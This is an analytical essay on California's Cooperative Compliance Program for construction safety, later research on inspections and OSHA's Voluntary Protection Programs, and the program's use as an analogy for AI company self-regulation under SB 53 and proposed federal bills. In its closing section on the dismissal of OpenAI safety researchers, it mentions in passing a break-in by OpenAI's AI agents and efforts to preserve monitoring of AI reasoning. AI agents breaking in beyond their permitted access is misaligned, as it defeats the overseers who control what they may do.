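# Joseph Rees's Reforming the Workplace: California's experiment in workplace self-regulation and its use as a model

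## The California program and what Rees found

In 1979, California began an experiment in workplace safety called the Cooperative Compliance Program (CCP). At seven large construction sites, committees of workers and managers took over the routine work of state safety inspectors. The standard account is Joseph Rees's *Reforming the Workplace* (1988), a case study that relies heavily on the accounts of the people who ran the committees and worked under them. Rees concluded that the program succeeded and that other agencies could adapt it. Legal scholars have since cited the book as evidence that firms can regulate themselves when the state sets the terms. But seven sites is a small sample, and how far they support that conclusion depends on details of the program that a one-line citation leaves out.

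### Few inspectors, many rules

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it. The Act lets a state run its own program if the federal government approves it. California passed its own statute in 1973 and, according to OSHA's *State Plans*, won initial approval on May 1 of that year. The state's agency is called Cal/OSHA.

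OSHA was widely criticized in its first decade. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *An Assessment of OSHA* that the agency had focused on accidents when it should have focused on occupational disease, and had relied on direct regulation when it should have used incentives. Estlund (2004), in *Reconstituting the Law of the Workplace in an Era of Self-Regulation*, describes other critics who complained of too few inspectors and penalties, while business groups complained of too much regulation.

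Both camps could point to problems with OSHA's inspections. *Politics Polarity Limits OSHA Reform*, a 1979 article, reported that the agency had some 5 million worksites and 65 million workers to cover. Over half of its inspections were at small firms, which accounted for less than a fifth of serious injuries. Inspectors also had a motive to cite many violations, because a long list looked like good work. So a typical site was rarely inspected, and when it was, the inspector had an incentive to look for whatever was easiest to cite. Cal/OSHA concedes that it lacks the resources to inspect all the state's workplaces regularly, and that no set of standards will ever cover every activity in them.

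That second admission matters more than the first, because hiring more inspectors does nothing about it. The CCP's designers estimated that enforcing the regulations could prevent between 40 and 60 percent of lost-time injuries, meaning injuries that keep a worker off the job. Rees reports this figure second-hand, and it deserves some caution because the designers had a program to promote. But even if the top of their range is right, two in five of these injuries would still happen on a site that obeyed every rule.

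The problem is worse in construction. Meridian Research's *Worker Protection Programs in Construction* (1994), a review that OSHA commissioned, found that OSHA had done little to reduce injuries among construction workers, even though it spent a large part of its resources on them. In 1992 the industry had 5.7 lost-workday cases per 100 full-time workers, the highest rate of any major sector. One reason is that crews and hazards change with each phase of the job. Meridian Research judged that most sites need an inspection every day, sometimes more often. People who already work on the site can inspect that often, which no state agency can do.

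### What the state handed over and what it kept

Rees distinguishes three kinds of self-regulation by who writes the rules and who enforces them. In voluntary self-regulation, the firm or its industry does both, and government has no part. In mandated full self-regulation, the firm still does both, but government authorizes and monitors the arrangement and can intervene. In mandated partial self-regulation, government delegates only one of these tasks to the firm, which either writes rules that government enforces or enforces government's rules under its supervision.

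The CCP was partial in this sense. California went on writing the safety rules, and the sites enforced them. (Enforced self-regulation, a model that came later, would have each firm write its own rules for government to approve.)

A site joined the program when the construction company, the labor unions and Cal/OSHA all agreed to it. Rees's publisher describes the broader policy as self-regulation for industries "with proven safety records". Each site then had a joint safety committee of labor and management representatives. On at least one site, the management seat went to a superintendent, who was used to giving orders.

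The committees met weekly, inspected the site, and looked into workers' complaints. They handled most issues quickly. Somebody raised a hazard, somebody else proposed a fix, and the others nodded. Nobody needed to look up whether a regulation required the fix. A labor representative told Rees that on most issues there was hardly even an agreement to reach, since the committee resolved problems as they came up.

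When labor and management seriously disagreed, the procedure changed completely. Management would accept only changes that the workers could show the regulations required, so the workers had little choice but to argue on those terms. If the two sides could not agree on what a rule required, either could ask Cal/OSHA to decide, though they seldom had to.

In exchange, Cal/OSHA stopped its routine inspections of the site. *Overcoming Barriers to Better Regulation* (1993), a review essay that draws on Rees, lists four kinds of federal inspection. OSHA must respond to written requests from workers, investigate deaths and some other serious injuries, and sometimes return to check that a firm has fixed a violation. It has broad discretion only over the fourth kind, "programmed" inspections. These are the inspections an agency is free to bargain with, and Cal/OSHA now exempts the best-rated firms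 in its partnership programs from them.

So the state stopped its routine inspections but kept its rules and its power to settle disputes. This division of labor was less neat in practice. A committee that fixes hazards without asking what the regulations say is setting its own standard as well as enforcing the state's. That standard can be much stricter than the regulations as long as management agrees to it. If management stops agreeing, workers can get no more than the regulations require.

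### Whether California or Washington came first

The CCP began before OSHA announced a major shift toward self-regulation in 1982, although Rees's publisher says the program resulted from that shift. OSHA's *All About VPP*, a short history of the federal Voluntary Protection Programs, dates the experimental program in California to 1979 and the federal announcement to 1982. The Federal Register (1999) gives the exact date of the federal notice as July 2, 1982.

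California officials give the same account, as one would expect. Cal/OSHA calls itself the first agency in the nation to build a program on partnership with industry and labor. Rinaldi, the director of the state's Department of Industrial Relations, wrote in *Safety at the Workplace*, a 1986 letter to the Los Angeles Times, that California had pioneered the concept and the federal government had adopted it. OSHA's chronology is better evidence than either claim because OSHA gains nothing by crediting California.

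OSHA's entry for 1979 doesn't name the CCP, and Rinaldi mentions another California program from that year, a voluntary compliance scheme for small employers with about 300 participants. Both programs preceded the federal one, which resembles the CCP much more closely, since it takes well-run worksites off the ordinary inspection schedule.

California's experiment began before President Reagan took office, with unions as a party to it. Estlund places the start of the federal program later, at the height of deregulatory fervor under Reagan. An experiment begun then would invite the suspicion that "cooperation" just meant fewer inspections.

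In 1987 Governor George Deukmejian vetoed an $8 million appropriation for Cal/OSHA. Federal OSHA took over private workplaces, leaving the state responsible only for state and municipal workers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Official Admits That Cal/OSHA Was Superior to Federal Effort*. Any private construction site still working under a cooperative agreement lost its state partner. Voters later restored the agency through a ballot initiative.

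The CCP was a bargain with a handful of large projects, and it is easily confused with a broader rule that California adopted later. Since 1991 the state has required every covered employer, whether or not it has a union or a good record, to maintain an injury prevention program with regular self-inspections and a confidential way for employees to report hazards. Estlund refers readers to Rees for a description of that rule, but Rees's book came out three years before it.

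### Why the committees worked, according to Rees

Rees found that safety improved under the program, and later readers have accepted the finding. Estlund counts the book as one of two early, encouraging studies of cooperative safety regulation. Rees's explanation for the improvement, which is the more interesting part of the book, rests on what the committees were free to discuss and who took part in the discussions.

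Inspectors can act only on hazards that violate a rule, and even then the evidence may be disputed, since a firm can challenge a citation in a legal proceeding. The committees didn't need a violation or evidence that would hold up in such a proceeding. If a superintendent and a carpenter both thought a walkway looked dangerous, that was enough for the committee to act. If the program's designers were anywhere near right that roughly half of lost-time injuries are beyond the reach of the regulations, a committee that ignores the rulebook in easy cases can work to prevent many injuries that enforcement doesn't address. Committee members said most cases were easy.

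Many hazards on a building site come from workers doing things they know are unsafe, and how they take correction depends partly on who gives it. One worker told Rees that he lost his temper when the company's safety engineer corrected him, even when the engineer was right, because "he's just not one of us." He might say "okay, fine" and stay angry. A labor representative said the men wonder why a safety engineer is telling them anything when they have done the job for years and are still around. They give a fellow construction worker some of the same backtalk, but they know he has been in their position.

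The labor representatives said they could be blunter than the safety engineer. One, who had worked in the area for some twenty years and knew most of the people in the crafts, said he could be openly hostile to a man over a safety lapse without causing lasting bad feeling. He thought the same words from the safety engineer would cause lasting resentment.

A third part of the explanation came from a company safety officer, who told Rees that employees had generally thought of safety as the company's responsibility before the sites inspected themselves, and that now they were involved in it. The officer was a manager with a stake in the program, so this account of what workers thought carries less weight than the workers' own remarks, though it is consistent with them.

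Some of the interview evidence points the other way. When a dispute became serious and the parties went by the rules, some managers simply announced what the rules required. One labor representative said the superintendent on his committee felt no need to explain his decisions, and that explaining them would have weakened the superintendent's position. The representative described his manner with the committee as "This is the way it is boys." The workers could have called in Cal/OSHA, but deference seems to have kept some of them from pressing the point, even on sites where they had a union behind them.

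Appeals to the umpire might have been rare because the two sides nearly always agreed on what the rules said, or because labor sometimes gave up. The quotations support both explanations, and counting appeals would not distinguish between them.

### What seven sites can show

Sites were not randomly assigned to the CCP. The program took large, unionized projects that, if the publisher's description is accurate, had good safety records. A low injury rate at such a site has to be compared with something, and each of the obvious comparisons has problems.

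If the CCP sites had a lower injury rate than the industry average, that would be weak evidence for self-regulation, because big, well-organized projects can evidently beat the average by a wide margin under close supervision. According to Meridian Research, contractors working for the US Army Corps of Engineers had 1.34 to 1.54 lost-workday cases per 100 full-time workers between 1984 and 1988, about one-fifth of the national construction average of 6.8 to 6.9. The Corps wrote safety programs into its contracts, reviewed each contractor's paperwork at every major stage and inspected sites frequently.

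Comparing a site with its own past is better but still not a good test. Meridian Research reports that Pizzagalli, a Vermont construction company, used training, incentives and closer attention from management to cut its recordable injuries by almost 48 percent in the two years after it adopted a new safety program. Motivated companies can therefore improve quickly without the state handing over any of its duties. Hazards also change with each phase of construction, so a site's injury rate can fall merely because the dangerous part of the job is over.

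Shortly after the veto, a state official named Stranberg used a bad comparison to defend the federal takeover, saying that workplace deaths from violations of federal standards had fallen in the first half of 1988 compared with a year earlier under Cal/OSHA. According to the Los Angeles Times, a consultant to the state Senate's labor committee replied that the two sets of data were not comparable.

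Self-selection is a harder problem. When California expanded the idea into a new self-inspection program in the mid-1980s, only a few companies joined, and Rinaldi admitted to sharing the concern about why more did not. Firms that volunteer for such a program are unusual, and they probably already care more about safety than other firms do. This was partly the point of the CCP, because a state with too few inspectors should stop sending them to the sites that need them least. But then the benefit to look for is fewer injuries at the other sites, which get the freed-up inspectors, and a study of the seven participants cannot detect it.

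The program also made two changes at once, giving workers a committee with real duties and ending routine inspection. Nearly everything in Rees's explanation concerns the committee, including the quick fixes, the craft loyalty, and workers' willingness to listen to one another. None of that obviously requires ending routine inspection. The best evidence that ending it helped is the safety officer's remark about responsibility, the idea being that people take charge of safety once they stop thinking of it as somebody else's job. But it is only one remark, and the Corps of Engineers' results show that frequent inspection and very low injury rates can go together. Some Californians wanted the committees while keeping routine inspection. After the ballot initiative, a coalition called Worksafe urged the governor to require joint safety committees at every workplace with 25 or more employees,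 as part of a plan to strengthen Cal/OSHA, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Strengthen Cal/OSHA, Group Urges Governor*.

Rees's evidence is stronger on how the program worked, which case studies are good at showing. A randomized trial could have estimated how many injuries the program prevented without explaining why. Rees's interviews show that hazards were fixed without reference to any rule, and that workers accepted criticism from one another that they resented from a safety engineer. Seven sites are enough to establish that these things happen, but not how often they would happen elsewhere.

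Unions are the main reason to doubt this. A 1992 study by David Weil, cited by Meridian Research, found that OSHA inspected unionized construction sites more often and more thoroughly than other sites. If California's inspectors did the same, the CCP sites gave up more supervision than an average site would have, which makes good results there more impressive. But the explanation also depends on the union. The labor representative who could shout at people without making enemies had two decades of standing in the local crafts, and labor got its committee seat through an agreement the unions had signed.

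According to the publisher's summary, Rees argues that other agencies should tailor the approach to their own circumstances rather than copy it whole. Mark Seidenfeld, a legal scholar whom Estlund cites, accepted that safety committees had reduced accident rates at the California construction sites but thought their effectiveness in other contexts "remains an open question". The federal program that followed California's admitted non-union workplaces before that question was settled. Estlund notes that employees in those workplaces take part largely as individual volunteers.

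## Later statistical studies of inspection and self-regulation

People usually cite the CCP as evidence that firms can police themselves and that state inspectors can then step back. Rees's seven sites tested both claims at once. Later studies compared hundreds or thousands of workplaces, but most of them bear on only one of the claims.

### What an inspection does

The best-known evidence on inspection comes from Cal/OSHA, which inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. Inspections more often follow a complaint or an injury, which makes their effect hard to measure. Those workplaces tend to have high injury rates already, and a rate that has just jumped usually falls again even without an inspection.

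Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the randomly inspected firms with 409 others. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and part of California as its counterpart, and if several firms qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in number of employees. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that OSHA makes employers keep, because inspectors often find a log incomplete and make the firm record more injuries, so that injuries seem to rise after a visit.

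Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 17.7 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Levine (2012) presented the study to a House subcommittee under the same title and reported evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

They found no sign that this came with job losses or closures. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, against 5.6 percent of the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The estimate for employment growth is more precise than the one for sales growth. The interval for employment runs from a fall of 0.5 percent to a rise of 5.8 percent, which makes serious job losses unlikely. The interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, so the study can't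 rule out a substantial loss of sales.

Levine likened the analysis to a clinical trial. The Department of Labor, in an evidence review with the same title as the paper, classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The department's label is more accurate, because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its firms. They assembled a comparison group from uninspected firms instead, and some of those might have been drawn but not inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. Still, the two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, and it is hard to see what else would have made them differ afterwards.

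The three researchers got a cleaner test from a federal program in which OSHA had used a lottery to choose among non-construction workplaces with unusually high injury rates. This time they could compare the workplaces OSHA chose with the ones it passed over. Arnold Ventures, a funder of the research, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent across 13,251 establishments. That result came from the test the researchers had specified in advance, and it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, and within three years they also visited 24 percent of the rest, which would obscure any difference between the groups. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson,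 Levine and Toffel 2023), estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer injuries over five years. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but 9 percent may be an overestimate.

Rees could accept all of this. The California study covered ordinary firms in hazardous industries, which averaged 34 employees and had not volunteered for anything. The CCP's sites were large and selected for the program, and the state could still step in if needed. Inspections might well help ordinary firms but add little at sites like the CCP's, as the program's designers assumed.

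Part of that bet now has some support. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where inspections would prevent the most, and nearly as many by sending them where it expected the most injuries. An inspector whom a safe site doesn't need can therefore prevent more injuries elsewhere. These studies don't show whether the safe site stays safe without inspections, since none of the firms gave up inspections in exchange for a committee.

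They also do not show what would happen if inspections stopped. Levine told the subcommittee that the method does not capture how the threat of an inspection affects other workplaces. Every firm in both groups knew that the state could inspect it, so the 9.4 percent is the effect of an actual inspection beyond any effect of the threat.

### A duty to self-regulate that inspectors rarely checked

California's 1991 injury prevention rule bears more directly on the first claim, because it requires every employer to do some self-policing. The employer must put somebody in charge of the program, inspect its own workplace, investigate injuries and train workers. In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a draft for the research institute RAND, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) examined whether the rule had made workers safer. They left out construction, the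 CCP's own industry, because of gaps in the data, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

The researchers first looked at deaths and found that California's fatality rate did not improve relative to other states after the rule took effect. This is weak evidence against the rule because many other things affect a state's fatality rate, and the researchers said they could not have credited the rule with an improvement either. They then studied workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected, using injury reports that insurers send to the state, injury rates that OSHA collects mostly from manufacturers, and insurance ratings based on a firm's past claims. They tested whether firms that broke the rule had worse safety records beforehand. A more direct test was whether injuries fell after inspectors cited a firm and it came into compliance.

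They reported that Cal/OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 establishments a year out of more than 700,000, so the average establishment could expect a visit about once every 70 years or more. About a quarter of inspections found a violation of the rule. In two-thirds of those cases, inspectors cited only the general requirement to have an effective program and a written plan, and the agency's leaders said inspectors often asked only whether the written plan existed. Workplaces being inspected for the first time were no more likely to have a plan than such workplaces had been 20 years earlier. After citing a workplace, inspectors were much less likely to find another violation of the rule there.

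Many employers therefore ignored their legal duty to regulate themselves until they were inspected. Those without a written plan were mainly small, non-union workplaces, unlike the CCP's large, unionized sites.

In the final version, which RAND published in 2012, Mendeloff's team reported that injuries fell only where inspectors had cited one of the specific duties, such as training workers or surveying for hazards. At those workplaces the rate of recordable injuries dropped by more than 20 percent over the next two years. Citing a firm only for the missing document had no measurable effect. Inspectors did not assign these citations at random, and many of the specific ones came out of accident investigations, after which injury rates tend to fall anyway. The researchers analyzed accident inspections separately, which reduces that problem but does not remove it. The pattern also makes sense,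 because self-regulation can mean either keeping a written plan or having a committee inspect the site every week, and only the inspections lead directly to hazards being fixed.

### When firms keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied whether companies that commit to regulating themselves follow through. Their sample was industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, so the study concerned pollution regulated by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that finds and reports its own violations can get a lighter penalty. Short and Toffel treated such a report as a commitment to self-regulate and measured whether the facility's compliance then improved.

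Facilities that committed to regulate themselves were more likely to improve if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. The result about threats suits the CCP, whose sites joined by agreement, and the result about compliance records supports its preference for sites with good records. But the result about close surveillance is awkward for anybody who wants inspectors to withdraw. Levine, who cited this research at the hearing, noted that the Audit Policy doesn't promise its participants fewer inspections. He contrasted it with two voluntary environmental programs, one run by the chemical industry and one for ski areas, for which researchers had found no evidence of any benefit.

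Rees's argument may hold up better for workplace injury than for pollution. Smoke mostly harms people outside the plant, who have no seat on any committee, while a carpenter who reports a bad walkway has to use it. Close state surveillance might therefore matter less on a building site where workers have real power to get hazards fixed, though this cannot be tested with Short and Toffel's data.

Michael, in *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulations*, had reached a similar view in 1996 by surveying federal programs in workplace safety, food, pollution, transport and other fields. He concluded that government can leave compliance largely to firms under three conditions:

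1. The rules leave firms some choice of method, and firms are competent to make that choice.
2. Firms get an economic benefit that offsets the extra cost.
3. Firms report on their own compliance, while the agency monitors the program closely and keeps some traditional inspection and enforcement in reserve.

By his account, the programs that came closest to meeting all three conditions did best, and every program that fell short of full success had failed to meet at least one. This is a limited test, since he both set the conditions and judged the programs against them. Seven sites in one program can't show which features a program could do without, but the survey's comparison of many programs offers at least some clues.

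Michael opens by citing Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles estimated that 20 percent of people obey any rule because it is the law, 5 percent try to evade it, and the other 75 percent comply as long as they think the 5 percent will be caught. On that view, the inspectors held in reserve serve mainly to reassure honest firms that they aren't fools to comply.

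The CCP fits the third condition reasonably well, since Cal/OSHA kept its power to settle disputes and respond to complaints. It fits the second less clearly. Relief from inspection has some value for a large unionized site that inspectors visit often, but almost none for an average California employer, who might never be inspected. This may help explain why so few companies joined when the state applied the idea more widely in the mid-1980s.

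### What happened when OSHA stopped routine inspections

The federal Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) are the closest thing to a large trial of the second claim. They exempt approved sites from routine inspection, and they grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. To qualify, a site needs injury rates below its industry's average and must pass a review in which three to five OSHA staff spend about four days on site. Sites in the top tier, called Star, are reviewed again every three to five years. Temporary construction sites can enter a separate tier, which is reviewed every 12 to 18 months.

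These details come from *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. OSHA officials told the auditors that VPP sites had injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. Levine pointed out that this proves very little, because sites must have below-average rates to join the program and stay in it.

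Looking at trends in injury rates doesn't solve the problem. Levine asked the subcommittee to imagine that 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the program's methods, and that the methods are useless. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by chance and some will have more. Only the firms with fewer injuries qualify, so the members will all seem to have improved. A fair comparison would have to include the firms that tried and failed to get in.

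OSHA had no such comparison. It had hired Gallup to survey the sites, but only 34 percent completed the questionnaire and nobody validated their answers. GAO judged the findings unreliable. It also found that for 35 percent of the sampled sites with usable data, the injury rates the sites reported differed from those OSHA's reviewers noted.

GAO found more serious problems with oversight. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 VPP sites. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the program until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status after inspectors cited it for seven serious violations related to a death.

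Within three months, Jordan Barab, then OSHA's acting head, issued *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), which ordered changes. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) still found that 236 of 1,834 participants (13 percent) had injury rates above their industry's average or had been cited for serious, willful or repeat violations. Most of them stayed in the program, and OSHA's policy let a site with high rates remain for up to six years.

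OSHA replied that injury rates are only one of many things it looks at, and that a site with an above-average rate is not necessarily failing its workers. This is reasonable, particularly for small sites, where one or two accidents can change the rate a lot. But OSHA had offered those same rates as its best evidence that the program worked, which makes its reply less persuasive.

The program's other defenders mostly asked for the means to act on the audit rather than disputing it. In EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP*, the participants' association backed GAO's proposals and argued that proper funding would address them. It also quoted a 2004 GAO report in which employers and employees at nine worksites said that injuries had fallen and relations with OSHA had improved. Some workers told GAO much the same in 2009. At one site, the program had dealt with several hazards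 that workers had been trying to get corrected for years.

The auditors checked whether OSHA was following its own rules and whether those rules made sense. Neither audit measured whether sites became more dangerous once routine inspections stopped. But the findings bear on the second claim, because an agency that withdraws its inspectors has to notice when a site no longer deserves the exemption, and OSHA often didn't notice or didn't act. Cal/OSHA had seven sites to monitor, while OSHA had about two thousand, which its staff tracked in at least 11 databases that did not match.

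OSHA has continued to revise the program, most recently in a directive that took effect on June 16, 2026. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems*, the directive makes worker participation a separate element of the safety system that sites must have. It also adds coordination with contractors, which matters a great deal in construction and which the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *VPP Processes Need to be Improved* (2017) had identified as a weakness.

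### What interviews can add

A comparison of 818 firms can show that inspections reduced injuries, but not what happened inside the firms afterwards. Levine says that firms may have fixed the violations, learned something from the inspector, or become more alert to danger. He told the subcommittee that qualitative research on how inspectors affect workers and employers was an important complement to studies like his. Rees did this kind of research when he interviewed the committees.

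Interviews can also show when injury statistics are wrong. Some employees at VPP sites told GAO that managers used the program's injury-rate requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries, which would make a site look safer in the statistics than it was.

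## The case as an analogy for self-regulation by AI companies

Writers on AI governance do not appear to cite Rees directly. The nearest link is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite drew on his book. Under their model, called enforced self-regulation, a firm writes its own rules, the government approves them, and breaking them is an offense.

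### From enforced self-regulation to licensed auditors

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) cite Ayres and Braithwaite only in passing, as a source on regulation that requires firms to assess their own risks and write a plan for managing them. Clark, then at OpenAI, and Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, wanted a different approach for AI, arguing that self-regulation lacks political accountability and leaves most of the power with companies that have a conflict of interest.

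Under their scheme, government would decide what regulation has to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Licensed private regulators would work out how to achieve it and sell their services to AI companies. Each company would have to hire a regulator but could switch to a cheaper one. To keep regulators from winning customers by being lax, government would test whether each regulator met the targets and could revoke the license of any that failed.

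Clark and Hadfield warned that private regulators could help their customers cheat. They added that competition among regulators could fail if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI, because there would be too few customers to support several regulators.

Congress has not enacted anything like this, but several recent proposals rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would audit AI developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions a Virginia law that directs state officials to study the idea but imposes no requirements. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of such a regime. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says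 the auditors would need licenses and would audit large developers twice a year. A follow-up post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, reports that members of both parties introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026.

These auditors resemble Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, whether or not the drafters had read their paper. Clark and Hadfield's concern about numbers also applies to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

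### What SB 53 leaves to the companies

California has since begun another experiment in delegation. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, puts its main duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and breaking the company's own framework counts as a violation. The law creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, according to a press release from California Senate District 11, the office of the bill's author.

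Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen other authors, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. (The report discloses that one of its authors now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser at OpenAI.)

Under the CCP, sites enforced rules that the state wrote, whereas under SB 53 the state enforces rules that companies write. Rees would have called both arrangements partial self-regulation, but they differ in what workers can insist on when managers disagree with them. A worker who could not persuade the superintendent of a CCP site could still insist on what the state's regulations required. Under SB 53, an employee who cannot persuade a manager can mostly insist only on what the company has promised.

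A company can also promise very little under SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that a developer could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The paper adds that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. SB 53 does require the company to publish its reasons for a material change, which might embarrass the company but doesn't prevent the change.

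SB 53 therefore has two of the three steps of enforced self-regulation. The firm writes its own rules and faces a penalty for breaking them, but no official has to approve the rules first. Requiring approval would stop a firm from writing rules that are too easy to meet.

This gap is unsurprising given which bills become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills through June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice passed into law. Developers had published voluntary safety policies for years before SB 53 made the practice compulsory, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had already classed their voluntary efforts as self-regulation.

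A compulsory document may do little by itself. RAND's study of California's 1991 injury prevention rule found no measurable benefit from citing firms merely for lacking a written plan. SB 53 is better than a rule that only requires a document, because a company must also follow its framework. But someone has to notice when a company doesn't, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without required outside audits, the state will catch only fairly egregious cases.

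The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties in the House, would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. This looks more like the Army Corps of Engineers' projects, where the client inspected constantly and injuries were rare, than like the CCP, which took inspectors off the site. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

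Representative Sara Jacobs of California defends the bill in a press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), by saying that "No industry gets to police itself." This is historically wrong, since seven construction sites in her state did much of their own policing, and OSHA later exempted about two thousand workplaces from routine inspection. But none of them were allowed to write the safety rules, so Jacobs has a point about AI.

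### What carries over from the building sites

The best argument for the analogy is that insiders know more than outsiders. The CCP's committees used that knowledge to fix hazards that no rule covered. AI needs this kind of judgment even more than construction did, because companies release new models faster than anybody can write rules for them. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors give much the same reason for letting companies design their own practices. But committees that ignored the rulebook in easy cases could still use it in hard ones, while AI companies mostly have only the rules they wrote themselves.

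The shortage of regulators carries over less well to AI. Cal/OSHA could not keep up with 700,000 workplaces, whereas an agency could easily station people at five labs. But it might lack staff and tools good enough to test every new model. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a proposed federal requirement to assess models before release would bind only to the extent that CAISI could carry it out. The gap in resources is not new. Clark and Hadfield noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, compared with about $6 billion for the entire National Science Foundation.

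The CCP's designers wanted to free inspectors for more dangerous sites, but an agency that left the frontier labs to regulate themselves would have no labs more dangerous than these to send its evaluators to. Delegation could still save the agency money and let it draw on the companies' expertise, but it could get that expertise without withdrawing its evaluators, as the Army Corps did with its contractors.

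Another weakness of purely voluntary schemes is that an industry body can't compel a company that stays out. For this reason, *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. In California, by contrast, a building site that stayed out of the CCP was still subject to ordinary state inspection. The paper does give self-regulation one advantage, in preserving people's ability to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works.

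### Staff without a union

The committees Rees studied worked partly because workers would report hazards and accept criticism from one another. AI companies employ people whose job is to find hazards, and many of them care deeply about it. These employees could check management much as the labor representatives did, provided they can disagree with it without losing their jobs.

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling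 sensitive information." It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a break-in by its AI agents, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, which sounds like the one area where *Beyond Training* gives self-regulation an advantage. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

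Outsiders can't tell who is right, and companies do have secrets that employees shouldn't share. But the comparison with the CCP doesn't depend on who is right, because either way OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the breach and decided the punishment. The researchers then addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety bodies, as Bot Mutiny notes, because there was no equivalent of Cal/OSHA to appeal to. Even on CCP sites, where workers had a union and could appeal to the state, some gave in to the superintendent. Employees with neither will probably give in more often. The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

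SB 53's whistleblower provisions fill only part of this gap. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

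AI researchers have some power that a carpenter lacks, because they are hard to replace and the letter made national news within a day. That may make a company hesitate to dismiss the next researcher. But publicity only helps once a dispute is bad enough to be news, and the CCP's committees dealt with most hazards long before that point.

### Hazards without an injury log

Injuries and insurance claims are an agreed, if imperfect, measure of safety failures in construction, and researchers such as Levine can count them. AI companies have no such measure for the risks that worry people most, so outsiders have to judge the companies' arguments that their models are safe.

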